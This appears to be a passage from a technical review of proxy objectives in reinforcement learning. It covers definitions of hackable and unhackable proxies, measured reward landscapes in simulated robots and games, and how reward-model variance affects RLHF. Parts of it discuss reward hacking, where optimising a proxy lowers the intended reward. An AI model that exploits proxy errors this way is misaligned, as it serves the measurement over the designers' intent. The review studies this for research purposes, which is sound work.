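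Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The start at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the start at (2, 2) doesn't. Because the process drives omitted attributes to their minimum, Actual Balance implies that it ends in a worse state than it started in. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives designers a useful check, which is whether the world would be worse than it is now if an omitted attribute were as low as it could go.

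A more basic objection to both versions is that the model lets the robot trade any attribute for any other within the budget, while many things people value tend to rise and fall together. If a platform can't raise its revenue for long without satisfied users, optimising a proxy that measures only revenue may protect their satisfaction too. The model doesn't settle how far such links hold under strong optimisation, which is an empirical question.

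Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either preventing the robot from changing the omitted attributes or updating the proxy as the world changes. Combining the two provably reaches the best state, under some further assumptions. Neth objects that this requires measuring all the attributes and how much each one matters, and that designers use proxies because they can't do that. He finds it more realistic to stop optimising when things get worse, but acknowledges that the harm may be delayed or have another cause. The rule based on the projected angle doesn't require anyone to observe the intended objective during training, but it does require the bound θ.

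### Unhackable proxies

Designers might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it and whatever route the optimisation takes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. When the intended reward ranks one policy above another, an unhackable proxy may rank them equally, but it never reverses their order.

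They proved that almost no such proxies exist. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because, unless two non-constant linear functions on the polytope increase in the same direction, some movement raises one and lowers the other. In the triangle, a step of (0.1, −0.1) from an interior point raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the intended objective by 0.02. The theorem still applies if the agent only uses policies close to optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic ones, because these sets also leave room to move in every direction.

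If the agent has only a finite set of policies, however, and they don't all have the same occupancy measure, every intended reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't randomise which rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together.

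Randomness makes the first proxy hackable as well. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first scores 1 on both measures. The second scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the intended reward, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

A proxy can be hackable even if training never moves from a better policy to a worse one, because hackability requires only that the proxy and the intended reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, any non-constant proxy at a non-zero projected angle from a non-constant intended reward was hackable, but about four in five of the data points showed no drop in the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts even complex policies with a low proxy score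 and a high intended one, which training would probably never find.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one that depends on where optimisation ends. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the new definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the intended reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower intended return than that reference policy. Whether a proxy counts as hackable can therefore depend on the reference policy. In the triangle, the final value of 0.7 is an improvement on a reference policy at (0, 0) but a loss compared with one at (2, 1). Neither comparison captures the fall from the peak of 1.35 earlier in the ascent. The same kind of fall appears when language models are trained against learned reward models.

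## Measured reward surfaces in simulated robots and games

Nobody can compute the return at every parameter setting of a neural network that controls a simulated robot, so researchers sample it. They train a network, change its parameters slightly and measure the return again. In these experiments, the return is the intended objective, and the proxy is the quantity that each training update is designed to increase.

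### Slices through a landscape

The simplest plot shows the return J(θ\* + αd) for a range of α, where θ\* is the trained parameters and d is a direction in parameter space. Adding a second direction e gives a surface, J(θ\* + αd + βe). The directions can be random, or they can point along the algorithm's next update or towards another trained network. *GradVis* (2019), a plotting toolkit, can also use principal component analysis (PCA) of saved checkpoints to find the two directions in which the parameters varied most during training.

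The directions need a sensible scale. Because one layer's weights can grow while the next layer's shrink to compensate, a step of fixed length may be a small change to one layer and a large change to the other. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) introduced filter normalisation, which rescales each neuron's part of the direction to the length of that neuron's own weights:

$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{d_{ij}}{\lVert d_{ij}\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_{ij}\rVert,$$

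where i is the layer and j the neuron or filter. With this scaling, the sharpness of the plots correlated well with error on new data, while unscaled plots could be very misleading. It doesn't always work. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that values still explode in some networks, because the scaling limits the change in the weights but not in the layers' outputs.

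A plane also leaves out nearly all of a space with millions of dimensions. Suppose that 10 out of a million directions have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none. A random direction of length one then has an expected curvature of 0.001, so the plot looks flat. A peak in a slice may also be a saddle in the full space, because the slice can miss the directions in which the reward rises. A cliff in a slice is better evidence, because it shows that the full surface has at least one cliff. A dip on the straight line between two networks shows only that the reward falls along that line, since a curved path may avoid the dip.

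Researchers can also look for the sharpest direction. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without computing the full matrix, and repeating this turns almost any starting vector towards the direction with the strongest curvature. Sharpness matters when choosing a step size. On the loss λx²/2, gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, so x grows in magnitude once λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01.

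*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* found that regularisation could improve a small language classifier while increasing its sharpness, so high sharpness is not always a bad sign. In image generation, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats sharpness in a learned reward as a sign of reward hacking. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a different geometric measure, the local learning coefficient, to follow an agent through stages of training.

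### The surrogate that PPO climbs

PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then takes many small gradient steps on that batch. Measuring the return of each new policy would require new experience, so PPO optimises a surrogate objective that it can compute from the old batch. The surrogate is calculated from each action's advantage Â and probability ratio ρ. The advantage estimates how much better the action is than the old policy's average in that situation. The ratio is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The average of ρÂ rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely.

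The surrogate can mislead far from the old policy, as the two-step combination lock with return p₁p₂ shows. If both probabilities start at 0.5, the return is 0.25, and the surrogate with exact advantages predicts that a new policy will earn 0.5(p₁ + p₂) − 0.25. This is accurate close to the old policy. At (0.6, 0.6), the prediction is 0.35 and the true return is 0.36. At (1, 0.1), the surrogate predicts a rise to 0.30, but the true return falls to 0.10. The error arises because the surrogate weights each situation by how often the old policy reached it, while the new policy reaches the second step twice as often and nearly always fails there.

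PPO limits this error by clipping. Its full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right],$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, PPO gains nothing by raising the ratio of a good action above 1.2 or lowering that of a bad action below 0.8. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, changes for the worse still count in full, and *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the surrogate. In the lock, the clipped objective falls by 0.15 for the move to (1, 0.1), so PPO has no reason to make it. An older method, TRPO, instead puts a limit on how far the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones.

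In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the surrogates of both methods with the true return. They trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, to control a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each update used 2,048 time steps, which was then standard. They plotted the true return along two directions, the algorithm's update and a random direction, using a million steps for each point.

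Part of the apparent roughness was noise. On the humanoid task, a map of the return from few runs looked jagged, with no visible difference between good and bad points, while a map of the same region from many runs was fairly smooth. If sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an estimate from a million steps has about 1/22 the error of an estimate from 2,048 steps.

Noise explained only part of the disagreement between the surrogate and the true return. Early in training, directions that raised the surrogate generally raised the return too, but later such directions often lowered it. When Ilyas and colleagues gave TRPO several orders of magnitude more samples per update, its surrogate matched the return much more closely. PPO's surrogate did not, and PPO's updates consistently pointed towards lower return even with the larger samples.

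The gradient estimates were poor as well. On the humanoid task, Ilyas and colleagues compared estimates from batches of the usual size with one from ten million steps, and sometimes found no correlation or even a negative one. Yet the agents kept improving throughout training, although the later maps alone would have led one to expect the return to fall. A weak signal adding up over many updates might explain this, but Ilyas and colleagues left the explanation open. They showed examples of the mismatch but did not count how often it occurred. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) argues that the shape of the objective would keep policy optimisation difficult even with exact gradients.

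### Cliffs and plateaus in 27 environments

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped the return around PPO agents in 5 simple control tasks, 10 MuJoCo tasks and 12 Atari games. They took the best checkpoint from each training run and measured the return over a grid of filter-normalised random directions, with at least 200,000 time steps per point. Easy tasks had broad maxima, some of which filled the whole plot. Games with sparse rewards had flat regions, spikes or both. The map of Private Eye, for example, had a large region of zero reward, like the plateau of the combination lock, and a much higher maximum far away.

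Some of the spikes in the reward surfaces of the sparse-reward games may be sampling noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of a plotted point averaged 65% of the mean return, compared with less than 1% in the pole-balancing task CartPole.

A random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so Sullivan and colleagues also plotted the return along the gradient, which they estimated from a million steps. In almost every environment, they found some checkpoints where the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. How steep a drop looks depends on the scale of the plot, so they scaled every gradient to length one and counted a drop as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04. The fall also had to be at least a quarter of the range of returns across all the checkpoints plotted for that environment.

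They then tested whether the cliffs affected training. They continued training from 12 checkpoints with a cliff and 12 without, for 2,048 steps, with PPO and with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method without clipping. They repeated this under eight combinations of learning rate and batch length. A2C's average return fell on the cliff checkpoints in all eight combinations, by between 0.3% and 8.5%, and rose on the other checkpoints in seven.

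PPO's average return changed by no more than 0.4% in any condition. Sullivan and colleagues saw this as evidence that PPO succeeds because it avoids cliffs. But PPO also hardly improved at the checkpoints without cliffs, so it may just have been making very little progress. They also chose some settings so that A2C would step far enough to reach the cliffs, so the experiment doesn't show how often a well-tuned run falls off one.

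Designers can accidentally create cliffs in the reward surface. Many simulators save time by ending an episode when the robot falls over. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that this makes the objective discontinuous, because a tiny change in a parameter can determine whether the robot falls early and loses all its later reward.

### Policies that are one update from failure

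Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, removed sampling noise by using deterministic policies, deterministic physics and a fixed starting position, so each set of parameters had exactly one return. They took 600 policies from the training of three algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO) on each of several simulated robots. They applied 1,000 separate single updates to each policy, computing each update from a different batch of data, and measured the return after every one.

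Policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how likely a single update was to make them much worse. Rahn and colleagues measured this risk as the probability that one update would leave the return below half its most common value. It was close to zero for some policies and about 10% for others. In one comparison of two hopper policies with the same average return, the riskier one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the safer one hopped upright.

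The policies failed because an update made a working gait unstable. After such an update, a policy usually earned reward at the same rate as a successful one until it made a sudden misstep. The walker then fell over, which ended its episode. The half-cheetah, whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

The landscape was more orderly on a larger scale. For each robot, Rahn and colleagues drew straight lines between 500 pairs of policies from the same training run and 500 pairs from different runs. The return almost never collapsed along lines within a run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated the two policies, but lines between runs often crossed wide regions of very low return. Each run seems to settle in one region of related behaviours that contains both risky and safe policies.

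### Fractal return surfaces

Some return surfaces may be rough at every scale. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, derived a condition from chaos theory. Suppose that two runs start a tiny distance δ apart, and that the gap grows to about δe^(λt) after t steps. The number λ is the system's maximal Lyapunov exponent. With discount factor γ, the difference that this gap makes to the reward at step t has a weight of γ^t, so its contribution to the return grows or shrinks as (γe^λ)^t. If it shrinks, small changes in the policy have proportionally small effects. That guarantee is lost when

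$$\lambda > -\log\gamma.$$

The gap then grows by more than a factor of 1/γ per step. This threshold is about 11% growth per step when γ = 0.9, but only just over 1% at the common setting of γ = 0.99. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that a change of size δ in the parameters changes the return by at most a constant times δ^(−log γ/λ). Because the exponent is below 1, this bound allows infinite slopes.

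In one of their examples, a policy multiplies the state by a constant at each step until it reaches 1 or −1, and the cost at each step is the state's distance from zero. Suppose the constant is 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A run that starts at zero stays there and has zero cost, while one that starts at a millionth reaches 1 after 20 steps and has a total discounted cost of about 1.4. Starting a million times closer to zero still gives a cost of about 0.17.

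The condition permits a fractal surface but doesn't guarantee one. If every state had the same cost, the surface would be flat however chaotic the system was. The theory also assumes that episodes never end. If an episode is finite and the dynamics are smooth, the return is mathematically smooth, though its slopes may still be too steep to be useful.

Wang and colleagues tested for roughness by sampling parameters around a network's own, with increasing spread, and measuring the variance of the return. If slopes are bounded, halving the spread should cut the variance to about a quarter or less. For a swinging pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the variance fell to almost exactly a quarter. For the acrobot, a chaotic arm with two links, their estimate implies that it falls only to about 55%. The hopper also failed the test. Plots of the acrobot's cost, made with steps of a ten-millionth, became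 rougher as the discount factor γ rose towards 0.99.

These networks were untrained, with random parameters, and the experiments did not check whether training later failed where the surface was rough. The scale of measurement also matters, because a surface can be rough at small scales and still have an overall slope that training can follow. Sullivan and colleagues reported large maxima in the simple control tasks, which include a version of the acrobot, but they took far larger steps and averaged over many runs.

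Random actions help reveal that slope because they average the return over nearby behaviours. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) analyses this smoothing and finds that the objective moves further from the original problem as the noise smooths it more. The smoothed return is therefore another proxy, one that is easier to optimise than the original return.

### Measurements on newer and larger models

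The robots and games above are older systems with small networks, and some recent work still uses small tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) perturbs 64 copies of each trained policy and measures how large the change must be for half of them to fail the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which learn by testing random changes to the parameters, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did. The ratio depends on the threshold chosen, so any single figure for the width of a peak calls for caution.

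For language models, measuring the reward at each point takes a lot of computation. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral AI's reasoning models, maps the reward around a 24-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose a plane by applying PCA to the run's checkpoints, then generated 16 answers to each of 512 prompts at every point. Answers grew longer along one direction in the plane, and reward rose with their length until the length penalty and the maximum length took effect. Without the penalty, reward grew with the logarithm of length over the fitted range of 1,500 to 8,000 tokens. The plane contains the directions that training took, so the map describes the run well but can't rule out sharp drops in reward outside the plane.

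*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how benchmark performance changed as the weights of Llama and Qwen models moved in other directions. Along most of them, performance stayed nearly constant within some distance and then collapsed. These basins were easier to see in larger models. Their walls were steep partly because each answer was scored as right or wrong, which also causes the steps in a classifier's error count. The surface was smooth when the researchers used the probability of the answers instead.

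Researchers have also measured curvature in larger models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) estimates sharpness with fewer than ten forward passes and no Hessian computations. It shows that sharpness rises during training in a model with 7 billion parameters, as it does in small networks. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model tends to move the weights in directions of low curvature. Separate runs also tend to change the same weights. This tendency disappeared when the researchers rotated the weights without changing the model's outputs, so the pattern depends on the geometry produced by pretraining.

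Language model training can also maximise a surrogate that differs from the average score. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the spread of the scores for that question. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that, for a question the model gets right with probability p, this makes training follow the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. This function is steepest near 0 and 1. If an update raises accuracy on one question from 1% to 6% and lowers it on another from 50% to 40%, the surrogate rises by about 0.09 in total, although average accuracy falls from 25.5% to 23%. On a single question the surrogate and the accuracy always rise together, so they can conflict only when an update raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others.

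### Prediction or illustration

Researchers have used these measurements to predict failures over one or a few updates, but there is little evidence that they can predict how a whole training run will go. The cliff experiment is the clearest success, because Sullivan and colleagues identified the cliffs before A2C lost return on them. The work on fractal surfaces offers an explanation for difficulties that were already known.

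Rahn and colleagues ran a stronger test by checking whether an algorithm could use information about nearby policies to avoid failures. They modified TD3 so that, before accepting an update, it simulated many possible next updates from the new policy and averaged the worst returns. It rejected the update if this average was too far below the current policy's. After only 40 gradient steps, the modified algorithm had reduced the risk of a sudden collapse more than ordinary TD3 had.

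The procedure takes a lot of computation because it needs so many simulations. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for a sign of unstable updates that would take less computation to measure. They looked in the critic, the network that PPO uses to estimate returns, and expected updates to be less stable where its estimates correlated weakly with the returns after single updates. To improve stability, they used a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns and penalised distributions with heavy tails. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after one update, so lower is more stable.

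| Task | Critic's correlation with returns | PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

As Jabs and colleagues expected, the penalty improved performance on the three tasks with weaker correlations and reduced it on HalfCheetah. But four tasks are too few to establish the rule. Rejecting risky updates gave much smaller improvements here and also reduced performance on HalfCheetah.

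For language models, theory is more developed than forecasting. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) analyses which step sizes let training on automatically checked answers converge and which can make it fail. The Magistral map, by contrast, describes a run that had already succeeded. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* comes closest to a practical forecast. It measures the curvature of one task's loss along the updates for another, and uses this to choose how much pretraining data to mix into fine-tuning so that a model learns the new task without losing too much of what it already knew.

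## Reward models that give a language model too little to learn from

People usually find it easier to say which of two chatbot answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer, and then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The reward model is the proxy, and designers mostly judge it by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make the objective function so flat that training makes very little progress.

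### From comparisons to an objective

RLHF usually starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The standard method uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A score difference of 1 means that people would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 0.02 means 50.5%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

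$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

This is the logistic loss from classification, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt does not change the loss.

A policy gradient method then adjusts the language model's parameters θ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

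The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π_θ/π_ref) over the new policy's answers. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and ln 1000, or about 6.9, if the new policy always writes an answer that the reference policy writes one time in a thousand. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which limits how far training moves the model and so helps preserve what it learned earlier.

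### Why similar scores give a small gradient

A softmax policy has a number θ_y, called a logit, for each output y, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}.$$

A language model does this for each token (a word or part of a word), but the calculation is simplest if every complete answer has its own logit. Theorists call this a tabular policy. Raising θ_y increases π(y) at a rate of π(y)(1 − π(y)) and reduces every other π(z) at a rate of π(y)π(z). Without the KL penalty, the expected reward is J = Σ π(z)r(z), so its slope is

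$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

Training therefore raises the logits of answers that score above average, in proportion to how likely they already are. If all the likely answers have similar scores, r(y) − J is small for each of them, and π(y) is small for every other answer. Every slope is then close to zero, even if much better answers exist. The absolute values of the slopes add up to at most the standard deviation of the reward under the policy.

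Learning from examples doesn't have this problem. When the model is trained to imitate a good answer y, the slope of y's log probability with respect to its logit is 1 − π(y), which is largest when the model almost never writes y.

### Four answers and two reward models

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, and the third is truly best, followed by the second, the first and the fourth. The table gives the slope for each answer's logit under two reward models, A and B.

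| Answer | Probability | Score from A | Slope under A | Score from B | Slope under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.989 | 0.50 | −0.000119 | 0.1 | 0.000099 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.000099 | 0 | −0.000999 |
| Third (best) | 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.000020 | 1 | 0.000900 |
| Fourth | almost 0 | −1 | almost 0 | −0.5 | almost 0 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B wrongly ranks the first answer above the second, but it pushes the best answer up about 45 times as hard as Model A does. Model A's very low score for the fourth answer makes no difference, because the policy almost never writes that answer.

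B's advantage comes from how far apart its scores for the likely answers are, which accuracy doesn't measure. Its mistake isn't the cause, since scores of 0, 0.1, 1 and −0.5 would rank every pair correctly and still push the best answer up about 50 times as hard as A does.

With a KL penalty, the size of the reward differences also affects which policy training ends at. The optimal policy for the penalised objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/λ). With λ = 0.05, complete optimisation would raise the best answer's probability from 0.1% to only 0.15% under A, but to almost 100% under B.

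### Earlier results on softmax policies

Theorists already knew that policy gradients could be slow for softmax policies. As Razin and colleagues recount, Mei, Agarwal and their colleagues showed that the gradient vanishes when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one output, and Li and colleagues showed that convergence can take exponential time. This matters less for language models, which usually spread their probability over many answers.

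A language model's answers to a prompt can vary widely and still all get similar scores from the reward model. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for that prompt is then small. Its norm is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the answers and on how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The same bound applies to PPO's gradient at the start of each iteration.

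"Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models" reports that three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a collection of text-generation tasks, contain many prompts for which a pretrained model's outputs all receive nearly the same reward. The pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, had low average rewards on these prompts, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and bonuses for randomness didn't solve the problem. Briefly training the models on example outputs before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, using examples for only 1% of the prompts led to 96% of the reward reached when using examples for all of them.

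### Three theorems about training time

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. The 2025 theorems address this by bounding training time using the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of answers drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. In the example, the reward variance is about 0.0000014 for A and 0.00091 for B.

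All three theorems assume that training follows exact gradients in infinitesimal steps. Time here corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, which usually makes small differences harder to detect.

The first theorem applies to any language model that chooses tokens with a softmax. For any prompt and any γ above zero, the time needed to raise the expected true reward by γ is at least a constant times

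$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The average is over the training prompts. The constant depends on γ, λ, the maximum answer length and how strongly the parameters affect the logits during training. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long.

The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the answers into those with scores within some distance c of the average and those further away. The first group contributes at most a multiple of c to the gradient. The second has a total probability of at most the variance divided by c². Setting c to the cube root of the variance, up to a constant, limits both contributions to that order.
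2. Show that the variance can't rise quickly. Its rate of growth is at most a constant times its own 4/3 power, so a very low variance stays low for a long time.
3. Add up the small gradients to show that the parameters hardly move. The policy then hardly changes, so its expected reward can't change much either, whichever reward function measures it.

For tabular policies, the exponent improves to −1/2. With one prompt, the time is at least 2(1 − e^(−γ/2)) divided by the standard deviation of the reward. If γ is 0.1, the minimum is 83 units of time for A and 3.2 for B. Because these are only minimum times, a high variance makes fast training possible but does not guarantee it.

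The second theorem, which applies to tabular policies, compares two reward models for the same language model. One ranks every pair of answers correctly, but its scores are so close together that training takes arbitrarily long. The other gives a score of 1 to an answer whose true reward is more than γ above the initial average, and scores close to zero to all the others, mostly in the wrong order. It ranks at most a share 2/n of the pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible answers, but it raises the true reward in a time of order 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the high-reward answer.

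The construction shows that accuracy alone guarantees nothing about training speed. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. The construction doesn't show that inaccurate reward models tend to lead to fast training, because building this one requires knowing a good answer in advance. The fast case also requires a small KL penalty, and 1/p is still a long time if the good answer has a probability of one in a million.

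According to the third theorem, the best reward model can depend on the language model. Suppose a prompt has two very good answers. One reward model gives 1 to the first and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for the second. A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model. Under the second reward model, nearly everything it writes scores −1, so it learns very slowly. The opposite holds for a policy that favours the second answer, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

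### Training Pythia with seven rewards

To test these predictions, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. Asking people to judge all the answers would have been expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. This let them measure the intended objective, but the results only show how well training raised ArmoRM's scores and don't measure how much people liked the answers.

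The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on preferences from ArmoRM, and they differed in the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from Pythia itself (on-policy) rather than from UltraFeedback (off-policy). The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt but almost removed the differences between their scores on that half.

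They then rescaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect the exact gradient.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
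|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy gradient method was RLOO, which compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt. After one epoch of training, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with the reward model's variance, −0.283 with its on-policy accuracy, and 0.940 with an average of variance and accuracy. Training with the perfectly accurate but low-variance reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models.

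The negative correlation for accuracy depends heavily on that sixth model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five models trained in the usual way in the same order, so these five can't show which matters more. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and improvement depends on the choice of reward models.

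They repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, a smaller model, and the correlations between variance and true improvement were weaker:

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |

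In the third setting, the five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, so there was little difference between them from which to measure a correlation. Variance was a better predictor of the increase in the proxy, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98 across the four settings. That fits the theory, because variance affects how quickly training can raise the proxy, while accuracy affects how much of the gain carries over to the true reward.

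### Why a proxy beat the true reward at first

In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. Only about a quarter of the variation in ArmoRM's scores was between answers to the same prompt, compared with more than 60% for the two proxies with the most on-policy pairs. Those proxies ranked only about two-thirds of Pythia's own pairs correctly, but early in training this was enough for much of the improvement in proxy score to carry over to ArmoRM's score.

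The advantage didn't last. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Training on ArmoRM was slower, but ArmoRM had no errors for the language model to exploit. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. So the choice of reward model depends partly on how long training will run, and developers often run RLHF for only a few epochs.

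### Different reward models for different language models

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models. The table gives the increase in true reward for three language models, along with each reward model's score on RewardBench, a public test of accuracy.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
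| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each language model did best with a different reward model, although for Pythia-1B the gap between the top two was smaller than the variation between runs. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one language model. RM-Gemma-2B shows that high variance alone is not enough. It had the highest variance for all three language models and produced the largest increase in its own score each time, but it was the least accurate on their answers and never gave the best true reward.

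### Best-of-N sampling

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model on it. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

A is the better choice for best-of-N sampling, even though B gives policy gradient training a much stronger push towards the best answer. If N is 100, the samples include the best answer about 9.5% of the time, and both reward models then pick it. In about 57% of cases, the samples include the second answer but not the best one, and A correctly picks the second answer while B picks the first. An accuracy test measures what matters for best-of-N sampling but leaves out part of what matters for policy gradient training.

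### Methods for increasing the variance

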